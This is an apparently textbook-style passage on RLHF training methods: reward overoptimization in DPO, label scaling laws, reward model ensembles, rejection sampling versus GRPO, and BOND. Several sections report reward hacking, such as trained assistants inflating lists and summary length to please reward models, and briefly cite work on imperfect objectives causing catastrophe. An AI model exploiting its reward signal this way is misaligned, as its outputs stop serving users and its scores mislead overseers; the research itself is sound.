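DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results also improve and then worsen as optimization continues. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops widening the gap between the two responses in a pair once it is large enough. For each method and model size, they tried seven values of $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

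The win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same error as a quadratic in its square root. The 1-billion-parameter models started to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other two methods did, and at 6.9 billion parameters IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

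When $\beta$ was small, the best policy often appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data. Further training made the policy worse, even though it had not yet seen most of the labels. During DPO and SLiC training, the loss and the accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to the win rate, so a developer has to judge sampled responses to find the best checkpoint.

Rafailov and colleagues think the problem arises because these losses don't fully determine the probabilities of responses outside the data. In a toy task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Penalizing length changed the balance between win rate and divergence, but the win rate still fell at high divergence.

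### How the limit grows with labels

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy is allowed. With few labels, a larger $K$ eventually stops helping. With a small $K$, extra labels eventually stop helping.

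The formula comes from a simplified model of alignment. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them relevant. The developer chooses which $M$ pairs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards, and the starting policy picks among relevant responses without knowing the rewards either. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can then improve on the starting policy's average reward by more than

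$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum. The first uses an inequality that limits how much an average can change when the policy changes. For any function $f$ of the chosen response's reward, the new policy's average of $f$ is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the old policy's average of $e^f$. Take $f$ to be $t$ times the reward's distance from its mean. Under the old policy the reward is an ordinary normal draw, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

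$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second half of the argument starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. Rewards are independent, so the labels carry no information about any other response, and choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. About $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even given their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than pick the highest, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean. This argument doesn't depend on how the developer uses the labels, so in this model the ceiling applies to both DPO and methods with a reward model.

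Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. The developer takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair once, which reveals their full ranking. The policy draws a random group of about $e^K$ relevant responses from this set and returns the highest-ranked one. As $M$ and $K$ grow, its gain approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. The logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half that of $M$, so this is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling. The result also holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, because each response is in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

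### Testing the formula

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 responses to each, which they split into 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the gold model's labels.

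The researchers tested each reward model on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. They also reweighted the same responses by the exponential of their scores, which approximates the solution to the KL-penalized objective. In each setting, they fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to the peak rewards of ten reward models. The table shows the fraction of the variation in peak reward that each of four curves explains, where 1 is a perfect fit.

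| Reward model | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | clean | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | clean | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They distinguish much less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. With clean labels, a statistical test favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger reward models but couldn't separate the curves for the smallest. With noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model's ranking, $\log M$ fitted the smallest model's results slightly better.

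Returns to more labels diminish quickly on either curve. Increasing the number of labels 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, roughly doubles the natural logarithm of $M$, from 6.4 to 12.6, and raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. At $1.30 per label, the cost rises from $780 to $390,000.

The gain itself can rise by more than 40%, because the fitted curve has a free starting level $a$ and the theorem's ceiling depends on the unknown fraction $p$. If $p$ is 1%, the ceiling rises by 84% over the same range. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the curve better than it supports any forecast of the gain.

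The experiment's design limits what a developer can conclude from it. All the labels came from a model. The researchers didn't train a policy, so the results don't cover PPO, which uses KL divergence very differently from best-of-n. They also chose the best n using the gold rewards on the test prompts, which a developer can't do.

The researchers added labels by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, going from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The measured gains therefore reflect both more labels and more varied prompts, and collecting more labels on the same prompts might help less.

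The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent, unlike those of real text. A reward model can learn from some responses how to judge others. It did so here, since none of the test responses had appeared in a comparison. The theorem represents this generalization by $p$, but nobody has measured $p$.

The theorem also assumes that the developer picks the pairs without using earlier labels, so it doesn't cover the adaptive methods with which Asghari and colleagues matched offline training while using a tenth as many labels. It assumes a fixed set of responses too, whereas a policy that improves during training produces better responses to compare.

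The theorem sets a ceiling on the gold reward but doesn't explain why it falls. The reward model in its proof gives each response its correct expected reward, given the labels. As such a model is optimized harder, the average gold reward stops rising but never falls. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models that don't give responses their correct expected reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyse a similar selection problem in which a very capable system with a fixed, imperfect objective tends to cause a catastrophe. In their model, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

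### How large a KL budget the labels support

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting $K$ close to $\log(pM)$, where the two limits on the gain meet. For a developer with 5,000 labels, the limits meet at 9.2 nats if $p$ is 1, but at 4.6 nats (roughly best-of-270) if $p$ is 1%. The right budget therefore depends heavily on $p$, which the developer doesn't know.

The rule is more useful for deciding how to change the budget as labels accumulate. Best-of-n has a divergence of about $\log n - 1$, so keeping $K$ in line with $\log M$ means increasing n in proportion to the number of labels. With 64 times as many labels, Aouad and colleagues' rule multiplies n by 64, while the more cautious worst-case rule from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* multiplies it by 4.

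The rules differ because they make different assumptions about errors. The joint formula assumes the reward model makes the best use of its labels. The worst-case rule allows the errors to fall on exactly the responses that best-of-n would select.

Choosing the smaller budget gives up less reward than these multiples suggest. Suppose a budget of 4 nats was right before the developer collected more labels. Multiplying n by 64 raises the budget to about 8.2 nats, and multiplying it by 4 raises it to 5.4. Under the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ limit, the largest possible gains are 4.0 and 3.3 standard deviations, so the smaller budget gives up at most a fifth of the gain. Optimizing too far can lose much more if the gold reward falls. A developer who can't measure the true reward during optimization therefore has good reason to choose the smaller budget.

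### What more labels and prompts add in practice

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, which also found that more labels help the reward model but found less benefit from more policy training. The experiment trained more than 20 models with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters, mainly on maths, code and chat.

They first varied the data for a reward model that judges maths solutions, using up to 11,000 questions and 40 solutions per question. Adding questions or solutions improved the reward model's choices in both best-of-4 and best-of-64. For the same total number of solutions, more questions with fewer solutions each worked better than the reverse, especially in best-of-64. This supports the suspicion that Aouad and colleagues' gains came partly from adding prompts. A developer who can afford 5,000 comparisons should probably spread them over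 as many prompts as possible.

Adding more prompts for policy training helped much less. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts and ran PPO against a fixed reward model. The scores from the reward model kept rising, but accuracy on maths and coding tests improved quickly at first and then levelled off. We would expect this from the formula with $\min\{\log M, K\}$, because more training increases $K$ while the labels behind the reward model stay the same.

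Adding prompts can make a model worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered overall performance. The researchers suggest that good prompts are scarce.

Sampling more responses per prompt also had limited value in Hou and colleagues' experiments. The starting model averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised this to 52.3 using 4 responses per prompt and to 53.0 using 16. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, it reached 53.5 using 4 responses and 53.6 using 16. Using the larger reward model thus raised the average more than quadrupling the samples did. But the smaller reward model gave better results on AlignBench, a test of chat quality. Hou and colleagues suspect that the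 larger one overfitted noise in the human preferences.

Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in much smaller models. A stronger policy has less room to improve, and a reward model weaker than the policy may not score the policy's best answers highest.

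### Combining several reward models

If more labels are too expensive, a developer can train several reward models on the existing labels and combine their scores. This ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in the starting weights of their output layer and the order of their training data. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

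Suppose four reward models give a bad response a score of 0 and a fifth gives it 5, while all five give a decent response 0.8. The bad response wins if we rank by average score, 1 to 0.8. It loses if we rank by lowest score, 0 to 0.8. It also loses if we subtract half the variance from the average. The variance is 4 for the bad response and 0 for the decent one, so the scores become −1 and 0.8.

Coste and colleagues optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against 44-million-parameter reward models and scored the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples. All three ensembles, which used the lowest score, a variance penalty or the plain average, ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than the average single reward model's. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, the improvement was as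 much as 75%. The lowest score and the variance penalty prevented overoptimization with or without the reversed labels, but the plain average failed to with them.

With PPO, the two cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization, but preventing it required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty of 0.2, which also lowered the final gold reward. Using an ensemble added to the gains from larger reward models and more labels.

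Scoring with five reward models instead of one takes five times as many queries. In the earlier budget, scoring four million responses would cost $1,000 instead of $200. The extra $800 would buy about 615 human labels, but increasing the labels from 5,000 to 5,615 would raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by less than 1%. An ensemble therefore looks like the better use of the money, if its members' errors differ enough. It can also cost less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one shared network several output layers and reports that, in initial experiments, this worked as well as a full ensemble and used less memory and training time.

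### When the members share their errors

Reward models that start from the same pretrained network tend to make similar mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five copies of a language model with different random seeds. They trained five reward models from each copy, using human comparisons for summaries and for helpfulness. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

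The researchers then compared ensembles of five. Members of a pretrain ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while members of a finetune ensemble shared one. For summaries chosen by best-of-n, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and a larger reward model as the judge, the win rates against the starting policy were:

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
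| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% |

Using reward models with different pretraining more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. It also takes far more compute than training several reward models from the same pretrained network, as Coste and colleagues did.

Neither kind of ensemble eliminated overoptimization in policy training. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, although lists made up only roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became short and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. The members of the pretrain ensemble all gave these changes higher scores, so combining their scores couldn't prevent them.

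This result is less favourable than Coste and colleagues' for best-of-n, and the source of the labels may be part of the reason. Coste and colleagues added noise by reversing labels at random, and such noise can lead differently trained reward models to make different errors. People's labels can also contain consistent biases, such as a mild preference for longer summaries, which every reward model learns and policy training then exaggerates.

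Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine judge models, which makes them worth only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such question in the whole test. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

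The formula also shows how many more responses a developer can search. Afrin and Shihab prove that selecting the highest of n scores overstates the chosen response's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, if $v$ is the variance of the averaged error and its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Dividing $v$ by 2.2 lets the developer multiply $\log n$ by 2.2 without raising this limit. Best-of-1,000 with the nine judges would then have the same limit as best-of-24 with a single judge. If the nine judges' errors were independent, it would have the same limit as about best-of-2 with a single judge.

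Afrin and Shihab had up to five judges choose among a very weak model's 32 answers to each of a set of grade-school maths problems. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. It still picked correctly on only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways to combine the judges' scores clearly beat a plain average at finding correct answers.

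Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates lists by one point, their scores are the same as if lists really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can tell these cases apart, so the developer needs a judgement from outside the ensemble.

A stronger judge model is an imperfect solution, because the judge's own errors look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab had two such judges from different model families score the same answers. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The developer can check the maths answers against known ones, but open-ended prompts require new labels from the people the policy is supposed to satisfy.

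## Learning from the best samples or from all of them

A developer who has sampled and scored several responses to a prompt can train on them in two ways. GRPO uses all of them, including the bad ones. Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate only the best ones. It needs no baseline, and it runs on the same code used to train the model to imitate example answers.

### Sample, select, imitate

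Lambert describes a round of rejection sampling in four steps. The developer chooses prompts, samples 10 to 30 or more responses to each from the current model, scores them, and fine-tunes the model on those that score best.

The "best" samples can be the top response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. Suppose there are five prompts with four responses each. The top scores are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the third prompt has another response that scores 0.7. The first rule keeps one response per prompt. The second, if it also keeps five responses, drops the last prompt and keeps two responses to the third. The second rule is harder to justify with a Bradley-Terry reward model, because its training only compares responses to the same prompt.

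Lambert also suggests a control run on randomly chosen responses from the same pool. If the selected responses don't produce a better model than the random ones, the scores weren't helping. The control needs no new samples or queries.

Developers have also repeated the procedure in several ways. STaR (2022) samples one solution to each problem and trains the model on the correct ones. When a solution is wrong, STaR adds the correct answer to the prompt and has the model generate reasoning that leads to it. Each round restarts training from the original model. ReST (2023) samples several solutions and keeps the good ones. RAFT (2023) continues from the current policy, so each round trains on fresh samples.

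Some developers still use a single round of sampling and filtering between stages of reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (July 2026), a report on a Tencent model for robots, gives an example. The developers first used GRPO with groups of 16 to improve the model's reasoning. The improved model then wrote four solutions to each of a large set of questions. The developers kept about a million solutions whose final answers passed a verifier and whose reasoning a judge model found coherent, favouring questions on which the solutions agreed.

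The developers then returned to the pretrained model, because continuing from the GRPO policy would have carried over its narrow range of responses. They trained the pretrained model on these solutions and short direct answers. In a second stage of GRPO, they trained one copy on tasks with graded scores, such as pointing at an object, and another on tasks with right-or-wrong scores, then merged the two. The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the strongest rival of similar size. We can't tell from that comparison how much the rejection sampling contributed.

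### How many samples go to waste

If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, getting one accepted response takes $1/p$ samples on average. A GRPO group of eight responses produces an update only if it contains both a success and a failure, which happens with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$.

| Success rate | Samples per accepted response | Groups of eight with both outcomes | Samples per useful group |
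|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 8% | 104 |
| 10% | 10 | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 2 | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 8% | 104 |

Rejection sampling and GRPO are about equally wasteful on hard problems. At a success rate of 1%, either method needs about a hundred samples before it has anything to learn from. On easy problems, rejection sampling keeps nearly every response, while GRPO learns nothing from most groups. Keeping those responses helps little, since the policy already produces similar ones almost every time.

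At the earlier price of $0.0016 per 20,000-token maths solution, an accepted solution costs 16 cents when the success rate is 1% and a third of a cent when it is 50%. A million accepted solutions would cost $160,000 at the lower rate and $3,200 at the higher one. A developer can therefore save far more by choosing problems of suitable difficulty than by switching between these two methods.

### What each method maximizes

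The methods also give hard problems different amounts of influence on the policy. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work this out for right-or-wrong scores. The success rate $p$ is the total probability of all correct responses, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla p = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \;\big|\; y \text{ correct}\big]$$

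A plain policy gradient with scores of 1 and 0 follows $\nabla p$. In rejection sampling, the developer instead samples until a correct response appears and trains on that one. The average update is then the expectation on the right without the factor $p$. This equals $\nabla p / p$, the gradient of $\log p$, so rejection sampling maximizes the logarithm of the success rate. Raising the success rate on one problem from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it on another from 50% to 51% under the plain gradient, but 35 times as much under the logarithm.

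This result holds only if every problem counts equally. If the developer takes a fixed number of samples per problem and keeps every correct one, a problem solved 50% of the time supplies fifty times as many examples as one solved 1% of the time. The first update on the resulting dataset follows the plain policy gradient.

GRPO falls in between. It divides by the standard deviation of the scores, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies $\nabla p$ with unlimited samples and with eight samples per problem, calculated from Davis and Recht's formulas.

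| Success rate | Plain gradient | GRPO, unlimited | GRPO, eight | Rejection sampling, unlimited | Rejection sampling, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 2.6 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 2.6 | 1 | 1.0 |

With only eight samples, rejection sampling usually finds no correct response to the hardest problems and skips them, so most of the factor of 100 disappears. When only one of the eight samples is correct, that response counts eight times as much as it would under the plain gradient, as *ANCORA* (2026) points out. Unlike rejection sampling, GRPO also gives extra weight to problems that the policy has almost mastered.

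Suppose one adjustable number $z$ sets the success rate on a hard problem, with $p = \sigma(z)$, and the developer follows each method's exact gradient in small steps at the same learning rate. Going from 1% to 50% takes 19 times as many steps with the plain policy gradient as with rejection sampling, and 3.5 times as many with GRPO. A higher learning rate would speed up the plain gradient on this problem, but also on easier ones.

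*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the logarithm as an explicit training objective. It has a useful connection to repeated sampling. Let pass@k be the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, $1-(1-p)^k$. As *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the gradient of the logarithm is a weighted sum over every $k$:

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k$$

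The plain policy gradient uses only the first term. The logarithm also rewards solving a problem once in many attempts, which suits a developer who plans to sample repeatedly and check the results.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm, or GRPO's arcsine, to the success rate itself. For a single problem, maximizing any one of the three also maximizes the others. The same is true across many problems if the policy is flexible enough to solve them all. The choice affects the course of training and, when the policy can't solve every problem, which problems training prioritizes. None of the methods can learn from a problem that the policy never solves.

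### RAFT against GRPO on maths problems

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on problems from a collection of about 860,000, using an answer matcher as the verifier. In each iteration, they sampled four responses to each of 1,024 problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over three maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question.

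| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Plain policy gradient | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT, which learns only from correct responses, nearly matched PPO on the Qwen model. RAFT++ adds PPO's correction for samples generated by slightly older weights and its limit on how far each token's probability can move. It came within a point of GRPO on both models. RAFT with the correction but not the limit did worse than ordinary RAFT.

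To find out why GRPO beat the plain policy gradient, the researchers changed one thing at a time while training the Llama model and tracked the training reward. Correct responses scored +1 and wrong ones −1. When all four responses to a problem were wrong, the plain gradient lowered the probability of all four without evidence about what the policy should write instead. Dropping those problems brought the largest improvement. Dropping problems with four correct responses did little by itself, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing once both kinds of problem were removed. Reinforce-Rej is the plain policy gradient without either kind.

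Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO owes most of its advantage to ignoring problems with no correct response, but one of their own results complicates this. Subtracting the average reward of each problem's group of responses also cancels the update from those problems, yet that change alone didn't improve the reward, and it moved the policy further from its starting point. The harm from these problems also depends on the scoring, because if correct responses scored 1 and wrong ones 0, an all-wrong group would have no effect on the plain gradient.

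### What the failed samples add

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first hundred iterations, then slowed and fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's next token is, had dropped much more quickly. Xiong and colleagues infer that failed samples help the policy keep exploring. Letting RAFT++ raise token probabilities a little more in each update kept its entropy steadier and improved its later results.

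When scores are 1 or 0, an update from fresh successes alone has the same average direction as an update from all the samples, because subtracting a baseline from the scores doesn't change the average direction. Including the failures makes each update less noisy, and noise can reduce diversity. Suppose the policy always solves a problem, using two approaches equally often. If a batch contains three solutions that use one approach and one that uses the other, imitating all four makes the first approach more common, and the next batch will probably contain more of it. After enough rounds, one approach can disappear by chance. GRPO makes no update on this problem, because every response gets the same score.

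A single round of rejection sampling is also limited because all its samples come from the starting model. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared it with GRPO on a synthetic counting task, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and fixing the hypotheses before any training run. With equal numbers of samples, GRPO led by 8.4 percentage points on easy prompts and 9.2 on prompts of mixed difficulty. On a curated set, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and three rounds of rejection sampling closed only 3.2 points of that gap.

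The gap is much larger than the one between GRPO and RAFT++, which generated new samples in every iteration. Differences in task and setup could explain some of this, but the larger gap fits the earlier evidence that a policy learns best from its own recent responses.

### Which correct answers survive

Training can make a policy more accurate on the first attempt but less likely to find rare solutions. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) starts from an ideal policy that never gives a wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. If a model gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 5% and wrong answers 75%, the ideal policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%.

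They show that imitating filtered samples from the original model and reinforcement learning approach this ideal through different KL divergences. Imitation minimizes the forward divergence, which averages over the ideal policy's answers. Reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse divergence, which averages over the trained policy's answers, as the usual KL penalty does. A policy that always gives A has a reverse divergence of 0.22 nats, but its forward divergence is infinite because it never gives B. A policy that keeps A and B in proportion but is wrong 30% of the time has a forward divergence of 0.36 nats, but its reverse divergence is infinite because the ideal policy is never wrong. Imitation therefore favors keeping every solution, even with some errors, while reinforcement learning favors avoiding errors, even if some solutions are lost.

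Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on theorem proving in the formal language Lean, with a 7-billion-parameter model, 10,000 training problems and 200 test problems. The model trained using GRPO without a KL penalty was far more accurate than the starting model on a single attempt, but by 16 attempts the starting model had caught up. Training had made many problems easy for the model, but it failed in 256 attempts to solve others that the starting model could solve. For one problem, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

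The paper's own method, α-DPG, has a setting that moves between the two divergences. Near the reverse end, it behaved much like GRPO. Nearer the forward end, it solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method, and its first-attempt accuracy was still higher than the starting model's. A strong KL penalty also preserved GRPO's diversity but lowered its first-attempt accuracy somewhat.

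These results seem to contradict Xiong and colleagues, whose imitation method, RAFT++, lost diversity faster than GRPO, but the samples came from different sources. The forward divergence describes imitation of one fixed set of samples from the original model. RAFT++ trains the model on its own latest responses, so any solution that becomes rare in one round is likely to be missing from the next.

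*OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that recommends products and videos, a task in which breadth matters more than the top answer. Its developers added rejection sampling fine-tuning because GRPO made poor use of rare correct responses. The extra stage didn't always improve the first recommendation, but it clearly improved results in most categories when the model could return a longer list, as recommenders usually do.

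### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

Training on the top response to each prompt is also a way to imitate best-of-n while paying for the $n$ samples and queries only during training. At the earlier prices, sampling and scoring 16 responses to each of 100,000 prompts costs $184. If the trained policy answers as well as best-of-16, this becomes cheaper than running best-of-16 for every user after about 104,000 answers, not counting the computation for the updates.

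Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, found that imitating the winners alone falls short of this. Their method uses a second signal, based on a response's rank. Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that a given response equals or beats. When repeated responses are rare, best-of-n is the exact solution to the usual KL-penalized objective with

$$r(x,y) = \log u, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{n-1}$$

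This reward is 0 for the best response, −0.7 for a median one and −4.6 for one at the first percentile, so it penalizes bad responses more strongly than it favors excellent ones over good ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an absurdly high score for one response has no more effect than a score that narrowly ranks it first.

BOND combines imitation of the best-of-n samples, which minimizes the forward divergence, with a policy gradient on the rank reward, which minimizes the reverse divergence. On a news summarization task with $n = 8$, an equal mixture reduced both divergences. It also raised the rank of the policy's responses about as much as the policy gradient alone did, and more than imitation alone did.

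With a large $n$, each training example would require many responses, so the researchers increase $n$ in stages. The best of two responses from a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to the best of four from the original policy. If the policy imitated each stage perfectly, ten stages of comparing two responses at a time would give best-of-1,024.

The practical version, J-BOND, draws three samples per prompt at each step. Two come from an anchor model, whose weights are a moving average of the policy's. The policy learns to imitate the better of these two. The third sample comes from the policy itself and gets a penalty of log 16, or 2.8, if it scores below both anchor samples. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is 0.7, which matches the exact rank reward.

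With a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND reached higher scores for a given KL divergence than a plain policy gradient did with any of four KL penalties. Those scores came from the same reward model that guided training, so they couldn't reveal overoptimization. Google also used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models. J-BOND has no fixed $n$, and the policy kept moving away from the reference as training went on, so the developer still has to decide when to stop.

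Two other groups developed similar methods at about the same time. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch combine imitating the best response with DPO on the best and worst responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell use only the reverse divergence.

### When learning from a verifier outgrows imitation

Imitation may also fall further behind as models write longer solutions. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning a model to imitate $n$ correct solutions from an expert with fine-tuning the same model on $n$ of its own solutions, right and wrong, each with a score. Rejection sampling fine-tuning counts as imitation here because it uses the scores only to filter solutions.

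Both learners may write up to $H$ tokens, and the reward is the number of tokens left after the first correct answer. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model that solves the problem at token 300 gets about 700, and one that never solves it gets nothing. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfalls from the best policy near the starting model are

$$\text{imitation: at least } \frac{H}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{with scores: at most } \frac{H}{n}$$

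If $H$ and $n$ are both 10,000, these are 100 and 1. If $H$ and $n$ both rise to 40,000, they are 200 and 1. The gap therefore grows as $\sqrt{H}$ when the data grow in proportion to the token budget.

The lower bound for imitation holds in the worst case and assumes that the model's correct solutions vary widely in how many tokens they take. With that much variation, a limited number of examples leaves too much doubt about what the expert would do next at each point. The upper bound for the other learner instead assumes that a fixed share of the model's samples earn clearly more than its average reward, since otherwise the learner would have nothing better to find.

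In that proof, the learner trains a verifier on the scored solutions and then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable verifier that fits the data. This is more cautious than ordinary policy gradient training. The theorem also assumes that imitation learns from a fixed set of solutions, so it doesn't directly cover RAFT, which queries the verifier again in every round.

Setlur and colleagues first tested the prediction on an artificial task in which a small GPT-2 model had to write a hidden five-token sequence. They obtained the expert solutions by rejection sampling and counted only the accepted ones in $n$. Reinforcement learning against a trained verifier outperformed imitation by a wider margin as the token budget and the amount of data grew together.

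The experiments on real maths problems used best-of-n with a trained verifier, because reinforcement learning with long budgets took too much compute. Best-of-n was eight times as token-efficient and six times as data-efficient as the imitation model, which learned from sequences of wrong attempts that ended in a correct one. This supports the value of a verifier, but it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning as a training method.

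The theorem's conditions held reasonably well for the maths model. Its correct solutions varied in length, and about a quarter of them beat the average by the required margin. But on problems where the lengths varied little, imitation did better than best-of-n, because there was less to learn from the scores and the trained verifier sometimes picked a wrong answer. A developer can check which case applies by comparing the lengths of the correct solutions to each problem, using the samples already generated for rejection sampling.

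## Training on verifiers and on users' reactions

A developer who only wants correct final answers can use a verifier to label every response at almost no cost. Long training is more worthwhile with a verifier than with a fixed reward model, because each new response gets a new label and the rule for judging it stays the same however far the policy has moved. The developer also has less reason to keep the policy near the reference, or to train on stored responses when fresh ones also come with labels.

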